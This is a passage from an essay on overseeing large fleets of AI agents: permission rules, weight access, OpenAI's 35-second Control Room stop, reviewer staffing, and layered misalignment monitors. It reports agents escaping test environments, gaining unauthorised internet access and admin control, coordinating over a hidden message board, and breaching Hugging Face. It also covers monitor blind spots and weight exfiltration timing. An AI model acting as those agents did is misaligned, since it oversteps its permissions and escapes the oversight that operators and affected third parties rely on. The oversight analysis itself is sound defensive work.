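| Context | Do the circumstances allow it? | It may act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices |

The team that owns a tool writes the tool's rules in a text file, and a reviewer must approve every change. An approved change takes effect within 30 seconds. Control is mixed, in the terms used earlier, because each team writes its own rules but a common engine applies them all and some platform-wide limits bind everyone.

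Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents and recorded no unauthorised changes to data or settings. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% finished within 8.1 milliseconds. A central team managed the rules for the first three months. After the tool teams took over, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month.

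The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. The rules barred agents from changing the core platform or network devices. To change a device, an agent had to hand the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers had reviewed. Also, a harmful change would not count as unauthorised if a badly written rule permitted it.

All six authors work at Microsoft and assessed their own system without a comparison group. Some of the rule changes may have been faster only because staff had got used to the system after three months.

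The scale was also small. The agents performed about 450 operations a day, and the 30,000 agents in the example would perform 192,000 times as many. The study's abstract mentions "thousands of operations daily" for agents and playbooks together, but the 1,474 reported playbook runs average only about six a day if they cover the whole eight months.

A delay of a few milliseconds should hardly matter at the larger scale, because each agent acts only every 30 seconds, but mistaken refusals could be an obstacle. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and at that rate the 30,000 agents would get roughly 260,000 wrong refusals a day. Many would need no human attention, because the agent could find another permitted way to do the work, but tool teams would have to keep correcting their rules.

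Malik and colleagues acknowledge that tool teams may lack the security expertise to write good rules. Their system also requires the person who delegated the task to have an active session, which is awkward when a network fails at night. These problems justify some central help and some central limits, but the case for local rules still holds because the people who run a network device know better than a central office which changes could bring it down.

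### Access to the weights

The model weights need stricter rules than almost anything else an agent might reach. Revoking a database token stops the holder from using the database, but revoking access to the weights doesn't stop anyone from using a copy they have already made.

Few people or programs need to read the weights file. The inference engine and some training and research jobs must load it, but an ordinary agent never has to. Even an agent that runs experiments on a model can ask a scheduling program to load a named checkpoint on isolated machines and return the results. Under least privilege, nearly all of the 30,000 agents would therefore have no permission to read the weights.

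A developer could control moving the file elsewhere with a rule that Malik and colleagues apply to risky changes in their network: several people must approve each operation, and agents can't start the approval process. The rule has to cover every checkpoint and backup, since a thief needs only one good copy. The developer therefore needs a central list of where the copies are, because a research team that looks after its own checkpoints doesn't know where the others are.

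The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, which gives staff time to notice.

### Graded access for customers

A developer knows its employees but not most of its customers. It can still decide what each customer may do by asking for more evidence when the possible harm is greater. Anyone with an account might use the model for ordinary work, while a classifier blocks dangerous requests. A business that has proved its identity might get higher usage limits. A vaccine laboratory might need answers about pathogens that Anthropic's classifiers would normally block, and a security company might need a model to search for weaknesses in software. Before relaxing a safeguard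 for either, the developer would want to know who they are, what the work is and who will have access.

Careful vetting is feasible only for a small group of customers. Checking each of OpenAI's two million business customers for an hour would take about 1,100 people a year. If the company checked only those who asked for a risky capability, and they were one in a thousand, 11 people could spend ten hours on each in the same time.

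An identity check applies to the account holder, who may not be the person or agent using the account. A vetted laboratory could put its key into a shared program, and every agent in the building would have the laboratory's special access. The developer would see only valid requests from an approved customer. The laboratory therefore has to give particular people and agents separate credentials that expire quickly. The token guidelines that Help Net Security describes divide the work similarly. The cloud provider protects the signing keys and issues tokens securely, while the customer manages its access policies and reviews its permissions. If a token leaks, they have to work together to revoke it.

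### Where the standards stand

NIST (2026) issued the final version of these token guidelines in September. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles specifically for agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that the organisation can revoke. The principles also call for keeping what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and for people to step in when the stakes rise.

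The principles draw on more than 600 responses to the February concept paper. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans to test products in its laboratory and publish a practical guide. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in mid-November, before even a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

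The OpenID Foundation has produced AuthZEN, a common format for one system to query another about whether to allow an action. A bank could use it to keep its rules for agents in one place while its payment, customer and loan systems each enforce them.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises separate guidance on AI incidents that NIST and two other US agencies released in October. He objects that it leaves identity and tokens out of the activity organisations should monitor, and he wants every agent to have a narrow, short-lived credential that its owner can revoke. Parnes co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters to an organisation that finds somebody else's agent in its systems, because the token the agent used may be the only thing there that it can cut off. NIST's identity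 project will begin with agents inside companies and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later.

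## How is an order to stop carried out across thousands of instances?

Revoking a token shuts an agent out of one system, but the agent can still plan its next step and try another system. To stop it altogether, a company can end the harness that runs its loop, or cut off the model output that the loop needs. Ending the harness works well for a single agent, but if a job has 100 agents on dozens of machines, staff have to find every harness, and each one has to shut down properly on command. To cut off the output, the company only has to act where the model runs.

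*Control Room*, OpenAI's announcement of 9 November 2026, describes a central system that connects every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI announced it after several months in which the company's agents had escaped from their test environments. The agents had attacked Hugging Face and probed or hacked government websites in India, Australia, Canada and the US, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

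### From job ID to refused request

Control Room links the inference engine to two other components. The workload is the researcher's own program, such as a training experiment. The Control Room service keeps a list of jobs and of whether each may still receive model output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) follows one job through the system:

1. A researcher starts the job. Its code requests an identifier, the job ID, from Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case.
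2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.
3. Whenever the job needs model output, its code sends a request to an inference engine, together with the ID.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the model produces the output and the engine sends it back.
5. A person or a monitor orders a stop, and Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
6. The job sends another request. Control Room denies permission, so the engine refuses it.

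The job's code keeps running after the stop, but its agents get no more output. A job may use several models on many engines. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the stop works on all of them because every request from the job carries the same ID. Staff don't have to find out which chips are serving the job.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI, and treats full safety cases as a goal. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. Every research job involving agents now needs an approved case. This forces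 somebody to think about the risks before the job starts, although the approval could become outdated if researchers later change the experiment.

Registration also gives OpenAI an inventory of its research jobs. Oswal and Cadeddu worried that people would skip registering their agents if it took any effort. In OpenAI's system, researchers who skip it get no model output, and registering takes little effort because the job's code makes the request.

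The ID belongs to a job, so a stop affects every agent working on that job. Suppose the 30,000 agents in the running example work on 300 jobs of 100 agents each. Stopping the billing agent's job would also stop 99 other agents, most of which may be doing nothing wrong. A monitor that blocked actions at the same rate as Anthropic's internal one would block about 1,840 a day in this example. If each block stopped a whole job, each job would stop about six times a day on average. The company therefore needs a way to block single actions, and should stop a whole job only when the other agents may share the fault or be helping with it.

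If agents from several jobs are working together, staff have to stop each of those jobs. They can do this quickly only if the logs record which agents have communicated with each other.

### Why the check is in the inference engine

Requests to the models go through a few central, uniform code paths, so an engineer can add the stop check there once and it will apply to every job. OpenAI could instead have required researchers to build a stop function into their own programs, but Raj reports that the company considers this decentralised, often-changing code unsuitable for critical safety protections.

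In the example deployment, putting a stop function in each job's code would give the company 300 versions to maintain, and any of them could break when a researcher edited the program. If each version worked 99% of the time, an order to stop everything would fail on three jobs on average, and the chance of all 300 stopping would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Staff would have to stop the remaining jobs one at a time, perhaps during an emergency.

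Agents may also have permission to edit the job's code, since many of them write software. If the stop function were in that code, an agent could remove it by accident while tidying up the program. The inference engine is separate from the job's code, and an ordinary agent has no reason to have access to it.

The disadvantage is that a fault in the engine's check could affect all 300 jobs at once. This risk is still easier to manage, because engineers can test one piece of code thoroughly and run regular drills on it, which they could hardly do for hundreds of research programs that change every week.

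### Where the 35 seconds come from

A job can continue to make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop it. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. Without it, the engines would have to check with Control Room before every output, and Control Room would have to answer as many queries as there are requests to the models. With a cache, an engine can reuse a permission that Control Room gave a few seconds earlier, so it may keep using that permission for a short time after somebody has stopped the job.

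The 30,000 agents make 1,000 requests a second, so checking each request with the central service would mean 1,000 checks a second. If all the engines instead share one store, which gets a fresh answer for each of the 300 jobs every 35 seconds, the central service handles only about 9 checks a second (300 ÷ 35). If an order to stop a job arrives just after a refresh, the job's 100 agents can continue for 35 seconds. At one request per agent every 30 seconds, they would receive about 117 more outputs (100 × 35 ÷ 30). Orders arrive at random moments, so the average would be about half that.

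| How often the store refreshes each permission | Checks per second | Most outputs after a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| No store, every request checked | 1,000 | 0 |
| Every second | 300 | 3 |
| Every 5 seconds | 60 | 17 |
| Every 35 seconds | 9 | 117 |
| Every 5 minutes | 1 | 1,000 |

With a store, halving the delay doubles the load, because the number of checks per second multiplied by the number of late outputs is always about 1,000.

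The saving depends on the engines sharing the store. Suppose there were 200 engines, each with its own store, and requests went to them at random. Each engine would receive a request from a given job only about once a minute, so most permissions would expire before the engine could reuse them. The central service would still handle about 630 checks a second, and the delay would be as long as before.

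A company with 30,000 agents probably doesn't need a cache. If each agent acts every 30 seconds, the database handles a thousand simple look-ups a second, which is not a heavy load for a modern system. The permission checks that Malik and colleagues measured at Microsoft took about 3 milliseconds, which hardly matters at that pace. OpenAI's research traffic may be far heavier, since training and evaluation can involve sampling huge numbers of answers from a model. For comparison, the company's public API at one time processed 15 billion tokens a minute, which would be 100,000 requests a second at 2,500 tokens a request.

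OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The central service could get close by sending stop orders to the engines as soon as it receives them. However, an engine that received no order could not tell whether none had been sent or the connection had broken. The service would therefore also have to send a regular signal, perhaps once a second, and each engine would refuse all requests if the signal did not arrive. At that rate, 200 engines would require 200 messages a second, however many agents there were.

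### The time before the order

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Before that, a monitor has to detect the problem, and a person or the monitor has to decide on a stop. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

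If each of the two steps took the full 30 minutes, a job of 100 agents would produce 12,000 outputs before the order and at most 117 after it. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would prevent only about 1% of the total. In the September DNS incident, the shutdown took two and a half hours, long enough for a hundred agents to produce 30,000 outputs. Control Room could have removed any delay caused by the mechanics of the shutdown, but not the time staff spent working out what had happened.

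The 35 seconds matter more when a monitor, rather than a person, gives the order. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian news outlet The Insider, reports that a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can instruct Control Room to stop the job. If the monitor detects a problem within seconds and nobody has to confirm it, the cache could account for most of the remaining delay. Without that confirmation, the company would have to accept more mistaken stops.

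### What happens when the central service breaks down

An inference engine needs a rule for what to do if Control Room doesn't respond. A fail-open engine keeps serving requests, so an outage doesn't interrupt them, but nobody can stop a job until Control Room is working again. An attacker who disabled Control Room would also disable the ability to stop jobs.

OpenAI chose a fail-closed design, in which the engines reject all requests if Control Room is unavailable. The Insider reports that this applies whether the cause is a technical fault or an attack, and lasts until the service recovers. At the time of the announcement, the rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research within days.

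The drawback is that an outage at the centre halts all the work, including jobs that nobody wanted to stop. If the 30,000 agents depended on such a service, a 35-minute outage would lose 17,500 agent-hours and hold up 2.1 million actions. A service that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for almost nine hours a year, losing about 263,000 agent-hours. At 99.99%, the loss would still be about 26,000 agent-hours. Much of this work would only be late, because agents can resume once their requests succeed, but some jobs would fail and have to start again.

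Central management systems sometimes break down in ordinary use. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a cluster of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the models that served customers. The fault reduced the success rate of requests to one model for about 20 minutes and caused many more errors in ChatGPT's search function for about 35 minutes. The incident shows how a mistake in a central system can interrupt work outside its main purpose, although it did not involve a fail-closed system refusing requests.

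A company can reduce the risk by running the permission service on several machines in different places, so that if one fails, another can take over. Each machine then has to receive every stop order, or a stopped job might get permission from a machine that missed the order.

The cache can also keep jobs running through a short outage of the central service, if engines are allowed to use stored permissions while the service is down. With permissions that last 35 seconds, a 10-second outage would interrupt only the jobs whose permissions ran out during it, about 86 of the 300. If the company removed the cache to make stops immediate, the same outage would interrupt every job. A company that wants both immediate stops and few interruptions therefore needs a more reliable central service.

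A fail-closed design suits research because an interrupted experiment usually wastes only time and money. It's harder to justify for an agent that is halfway through repairing a network or moving records between two databases, since a sudden halt could leave the system in a worse state than finishing the task or never starting it. Such an agent needs a safe way to finish or undo its current step, and the people who run the network or database are best placed to design one.

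### What continues after a stop

Control Room relies on people and monitors to detect problems, so if a monitor misses a harmful action, no stop order follows. According to The Insider, OpenAI says its monitor discovered the September incident.

A stop also doesn't reverse what has already been done. If the billing agent has sent the command to delete 4,100 invoices, refusing its next request won't restore them. The job's code remains active too, so a long task an agent has already started, such as copying a set of files, may finish without further output from the model. Staff therefore need to end the job's remaining processes and revoke its tokens as well.

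The stop works only on engines that check with Control Room. The Insider reports that OpenAI continuously looks for models running outside the system. This can help find a misconfigured engine on the company's own machines, but not a copy of the weights on someone else's chips.

OpenAI has other safeguards for these reasons. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's 18 November statement on how it manages risk from training to release. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that it trains frontier models in environments without live internet access. After the September incident, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This stop was much broader than Control Room's, and it was a different kind of decision because the company had to find and close the gap before any of the jobs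 could safely continue.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well Control Room works. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system to end jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop. The 35-second maximum is the company's own figure. A test under heavy load would be particularly useful, because a serious incident may involve many jobs and requests at once. The number of stops would mean little by itself, since a count of zero could mean either that no job needed stopping or that the monitors missed the ones that did.

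### Withdrawing a hosted model from customers

Control Room is for research. Raj reports that OpenAI's systems for serving customers already had tools for withdrawing a model. Withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including the company's own employees. *Anthropic wyłącza swoje najlepsze modele AI po wydaniu zakazu przez rząd USA*, on the Polish business site Forsal.pl, cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put both products under export controls. They use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only vetted government cyber defenders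 and research partners could use Mythos 5.

Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) explains that the company had no way to verify its users' nationality. It could turn off the model centrally, but a central stop can be only as selective as the operator's identity records, and Anthropic had presumably never expected to need records of nationality.

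The order arrived at 17:21 Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) in the Estonian computing magazine Arvutimaailm. Forsal.pl reports that Anthropic said it complied immediately, and the company's notice to developers is dated 13 June. Control Room's 35 seconds cover only the technical step, but Anthropic also had to read the order, decide how to comply and tell its customers.

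Arvutimaailm reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and that requests from developers' own programs failed. New sessions in Anthropic's products went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers lost a model Anthropic had promised to include in their plans until 22 June. Forsal.pl compares the effect on businesses to losing their production software, with stalled client projects and financial losses, but gives no total. The damage was probably smaller than it would have been a year later, because few companies can have come to depend on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models remained available.

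Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government hadn't specified its concerns, but Anthropic believed officials had heard about a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. A fast shutdown leaves little time for such a dispute, so if the order is mistaken, users lose access until somebody reverses it.

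The suspension removed a model from use, but it didn't necessarily stop the customers' agents. A bank whose agents ran on Fable 5 could have switched them to Opus 4.8 and kept them running with the same access to its databases. Anthropic advised developers to move to its other models, which was reasonable when the concern was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. If the concern had been what the bank's agents were doing, either the bank would have had to stop them or Anthropic would have had to close the bank's account.

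## How many people does oversight take?

Stopping a job takes seconds once somebody has decided to stop it. The decision takes longer, because a person has to read what the agent was asked to do, compare that with what it did, and judge whether anything was wrong. A simple formula gives the number of people a developer needs for this work:

reviewers needed each day = actions a day × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per shift

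The 30,000 agents in the running example take 86.4 million actions a day. Suppose that the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000, that a person spends 15 minutes on each flag, and that breaks, meetings and handovers leave six productive hours in a shift. The monitor then raises 864 false flags a day. Reviewing them takes 216 hours, so 36 reviewers must be on duty every day, including weekends. If each reviewer works five days a week, the company must employ about 50 (36 × 7 ÷ 5). If holidays and illness leave each one with 220 working days a year, it needs about 60.

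All of these inputs except the number of agents are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when one of them is changed. Its last row uses the slower rate of work that Anthropic's published figures would allow.

| Assumption changed | Flags a day | Reviewers each day | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 864 | 36 | 50 |
| The monitor flags 1 harmless action in 10,000 | 8,640 | 360 | 504 |
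| The monitor flags 1 harmless action in 1,000,000 | 86 | 4 | 5 |
| A review takes 5 minutes | 864 | 12 | 17 |
| A review takes an hour | 864 | 144 | 202 |
| Each agent acts every 80 seconds | 324 | 14 | 19 |

If the monitor is ten times worse, a department of 50 people has to grow to 500. Improving the monitor can therefore save far more labour than getting reviewers to work faster.

Reviewers can also save time by reviewing all of a job's flags together, because they then need to read the background only once. If the agents work on 300 jobs, 864 flags are about three per job, and many will share a cause, such as an unclear instruction. If a reviewer spent 25 minutes on each job's flags, the company would need 21 reviewers a day instead of 36. This works only if each log entry identifies the job as well as the instance.

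### Why almost every flag is a false alarm

Suppose that one action in 10 million is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those. The agents then take about 8.6 harmful actions a day, and the monitor flags about 7.8 of them, missing about six a week. It also raises the 864 false flags a day. Fewer than 1% of all flags are for harmful actions, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in 100,000, because harmless actions are so much more common.

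A reviewer who handles 24 flags a shift would see a real one about once a working week, after more than a hundred false alarms. People in that position come to expect the next flag to be harmless. The company can measure how much this affects them by mixing in old cases with known answers.

The number of reviewers depends almost entirely on how many harmless actions the monitor flags. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the company would still need 36 reviewers a day, but only about one flag in 1,100 would be real. A manager might then ask why 50 people are finding so little. The manager couldn't tell from the reviewers' results alone whether the agents were behaving well or the monitor was missing the worst cases.

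Making the monitor more sensitive takes many more employees. Suppose engineers could raise its catch rate from 90% to 99%, but only by accepting ten times as many false flags. The company would catch about five more harmful actions a week and need about 450 more employees. That could be worth it for agents that control a power grid, but it would be hard to defend for agents that tidy up code.

### Cover at night and at weekends

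The formula gives the amount of work but not when it arrives. At 864 flags a day, one arrives every 100 seconds, day and night. If all 36 reviewers worked from nine to five, a flag raised just after they left would wait 16 hours.

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five once holidays and illness are included. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams all respond to serious alerts. If each kept one person at a desk around the clock, the three posts would need at least 12.6 people, however few alerts came in. A company can manage with fewer if responders sleep at home with a pager, but they then spend part of the response time waking up, logging in and finding out what they need to do.

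Oversight takes more people when reviewers need specialist knowledge. If the 864 flags fell evenly into 40 fields, such as banking, network engineering and biology, each field would have about 22 flags a day, slightly less than one reviewer's work. But keeping a specialist on duty at all hours in every field would take 168 people, more than three times the original 50. If a few hours' pause does little damage, a company can instead have generalists on duty at night who may pause a job until a specialist judges it in the morning.

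The review team also needs spare capacity. With twelve reviewers on each of three shifts, it can handle 36 flags an hour, which is the average number that arrive. If the number doubled for one hour, 36 flags would be left over, and the team would never catch up at the normal rate. With 20% more staff, about 29 flags would be left over, and the team would clear them in four hours. Serious incidents probably cause such bursts, since a fault in a shared model can affect many agents at once.

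### What existing workforces suggest

Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of the formula. Its monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. If people read them all, at 15 minutes each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or the productive time of about 830 employees. About 50 of the transcripts do reach a person, and reading those would take 12.5 hours, less than half of one employee's week. Even if each of the 50 needed six hours of investigation, ten employees could do the work.

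The same inputs can therefore require very different numbers of staff, depending on how much of the review is automated before a person gets involved. Anthropic's numbers don't show how many people handle the 50 transcripts, how long that takes, or how many of the other 99,950 a person would have judged differently.

Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's computers for intrusions, suggest what happens when staff receive more flags than they can investigate. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among these workers. If ten analysts each have six productive hours a day and receive 3,000 alerts between them, they have 72 seconds per alert. An understaffed centre can appear to keep up because every alert gets an answer, even though the analysts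 have had no time to investigate.

Social media content moderation is an older and larger form of oversight. Moderators apply published rules to posts, and many decisions take much less time than tracing an agent's work through several systems. A moderator who spends one minute on each decision can handle 360 cases in a shift, compared with 24 for the reviewer in the example. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official language of the Union. The breakdown matters because a large team of English speakers can't moderate posts in Finnish. The equivalent for AI agents would be a count of reviewers by field of expertise.

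OpenAI's published reforms set deadlines for its responders but don't specify how many there are. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, which describes an earlier OpenAI system, was unsure whether a company should reveal exactly how often it monitors its models' output. The worry presumably includes a model learning when nobody is likely to look. That would justify keeping shift schedules secret, but a yearly total of trained reviewers would reveal little that a model could use. An outside overseer would need that total and the number of flags to calculate how much reviewer time each flag gets.

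### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Having enough reviewers won't help if they make the wrong decision or if what they know isn't passed on. OpenAI already had a monitoring tool, staff on call and the power to stop the test when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
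|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents using the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, an alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
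| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running, with new restrictions | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to signs that its agents were involved | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Detection had worked on 27 June, when a person looked at the first alert and correctly identified the test it came from. The breach took place two weeks later, between 11 and 13 July. More reviewers would have made no difference, because the mistake was the decision to continue.

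The on-call staff's reasons for that decision are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Tracing the alert to a hacking test may have seemed to explain it, since such tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity. Staff who deal with many false alarms would find that explanation especially easy to accept.

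The evidence was stronger on 5 July, when responders had a broken service and proof that agents had administrator control of it. They repaired the service, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company did not yet understand the wider implications of the agents' messages and internet access. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an internal team had noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May, about 40 days earlier.

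This is a failure of ordinary record-keeping. If the May team had opened an incident file and the July responders had searched for earlier incidents with the same service, they would have found a pattern of agents working around their limits. Instead, each group saw only one part. The responders on 27 June had even linked the activity to the message board, but about a week later that information had not been passed on either.

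The restart of the tests on 7 July deserves as much attention as the decision on 27 June. The agents regained internet access the next day. A company under pressure to resume work will ask whether the broken service is working again. It should also ask whether the agents will behave differently, and somebody who isn't responsible for the test's schedule should have to agree that they will.

Hugging Face announced its security incident three days before an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own discovery. The alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the breach, and OpenAI at first treated itself as a possible victim. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies could then see that they were investigating the same incident.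 If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the discovery might have taken longer.

The dates support the case for staffing oversight at all hours. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The breach also began on a Saturday, and Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. A team that left at 6 p.m. on Friday and returned at 9 a.m. on Monday would have been away for 63 hours. OpenAI had people on call, so the alerts got a response, but a small weekend team may lack the knowledge or confidence to halt an important test.

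Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is an understatement, because the responders could have stopped the tests on 27 June and could have kept them stopped after 5 July.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important reform is the 30-minute rule. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes and must pause the training run or test unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

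The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the responders let the test run because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed a sufficient reason to let it continue. The fact that the activity came from a hacking test would not have been enough, because a legitimate test can still set off a real alert.

This will cause more mistaken pauses, but in research they should waste little work. Suppose one in a hundred of the 864 daily flags is serious enough to page the teams, and the teams fail to clear three of those roughly nine flags within 30 minutes. If each pause halts a job of 100 agents for two hours, the company loses 600 agent-hours a day out of 720,000, or less than 0.1%. Staff who fear blame for delaying an important experiment may overestimate this loss.

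The incident report adds several details:

- The most serious alerts, such as those about breaches of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people who answer can end the experiment.
- OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.
- A scale of severity will specify which behaviour staff must report upwards and how they must respond. It will cover attempts to get around limits and unauthorised coordination between agents.
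- The response plan will name the teams that have to take part.
- It will also specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The last item, which managers call decision rights, addresses the failures of 27 June and 7 July most directly. If the plan names one person who may approve a restart, that person has a reason to ask for the whole history before agreeing. Decision rights also protect a junior employee working on a Saturday night, who can order a pause without first finding a senior manager to share the blame.

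According to the incident report, the teams "are expected to" pause the work if problems remain unresolved, so the pause depends on people, who can miss a deadline. Automatic shutdown was still under development in August and covered only unanswered pages. Otto's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), in the security publication CyberScoop, slightly overstates this by saying that the work will pause automatically.

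A written deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a quick pause. The September DNS incident came a month after OpenAI announced the rule. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes after it came. That was much faster than in July, but the shutdown still took two and a half hours, five times as long as the rule allows for establishing that an alert is false.

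OpenAI has also run its current monitors on the recorded activity from July. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published.

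The replay shows that the monitors can recognise this incident, as expected after engineers have studied it closely. It can't show how the staff would have responded to the alert. On 27 June they had two weeks' warning, far more than the replay's 30 hours, but the test continued.

### Handing the review to AI

In March 2026, OpenAI was already using one of its models to monitor the coding agents its employees used. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts the scale at tens of millions of interactions. Spending one minute on each of ten million interactions would take people almost 28,000 shifts, so nobody is proposing to do this by hand. The July tests had no such monitor, even though the agents had the fewest safeguards there. OpenAI already had a suitable tool, the automatic reviewer for its coding product. According to the incident report, this reviewer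 would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions, based on preliminary experiments.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a much larger system with four automated layers before the human response. Misalignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intends, for example when it deceives its users or cheats in a test. The system works in this order:

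1. OpenAI uses probes like Anthropic's for the first check and accepts extra false alarms at this stage. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity that passes this check also goes on to the next layer. The most important training runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to that layer.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
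3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent looks at the wider context. It can read the agent's whole history, check the purpose of the test and run code in a closed environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and similar records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The third and fourth layers do much of the work for which the formula allows 15 minutes of human time. Some investigators look for security incidents, which may require somebody to step in, while others look for behaviour that researchers should study. This separation reduces the number of urgent alerts, because nobody has to respond immediately to behaviour that is odd but harmless.

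The reviewer reads important training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If a check came after 30 minutes, the alert took another 30 and the staff used their full 30, 90 minutes could pass before a pause. Speeding up only one of these steps would leave most of that delay.

The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it greatly reduces the labour needed. Suppose an AI investigator examines every flag in the running example and dismisses 95% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. About 43 false flags and 7 real ones would then reach people each day. Two reviewers could handle them, compared with 36 before, and one flag in seven would be real, which should make it easier for reviewers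 to stay alert.

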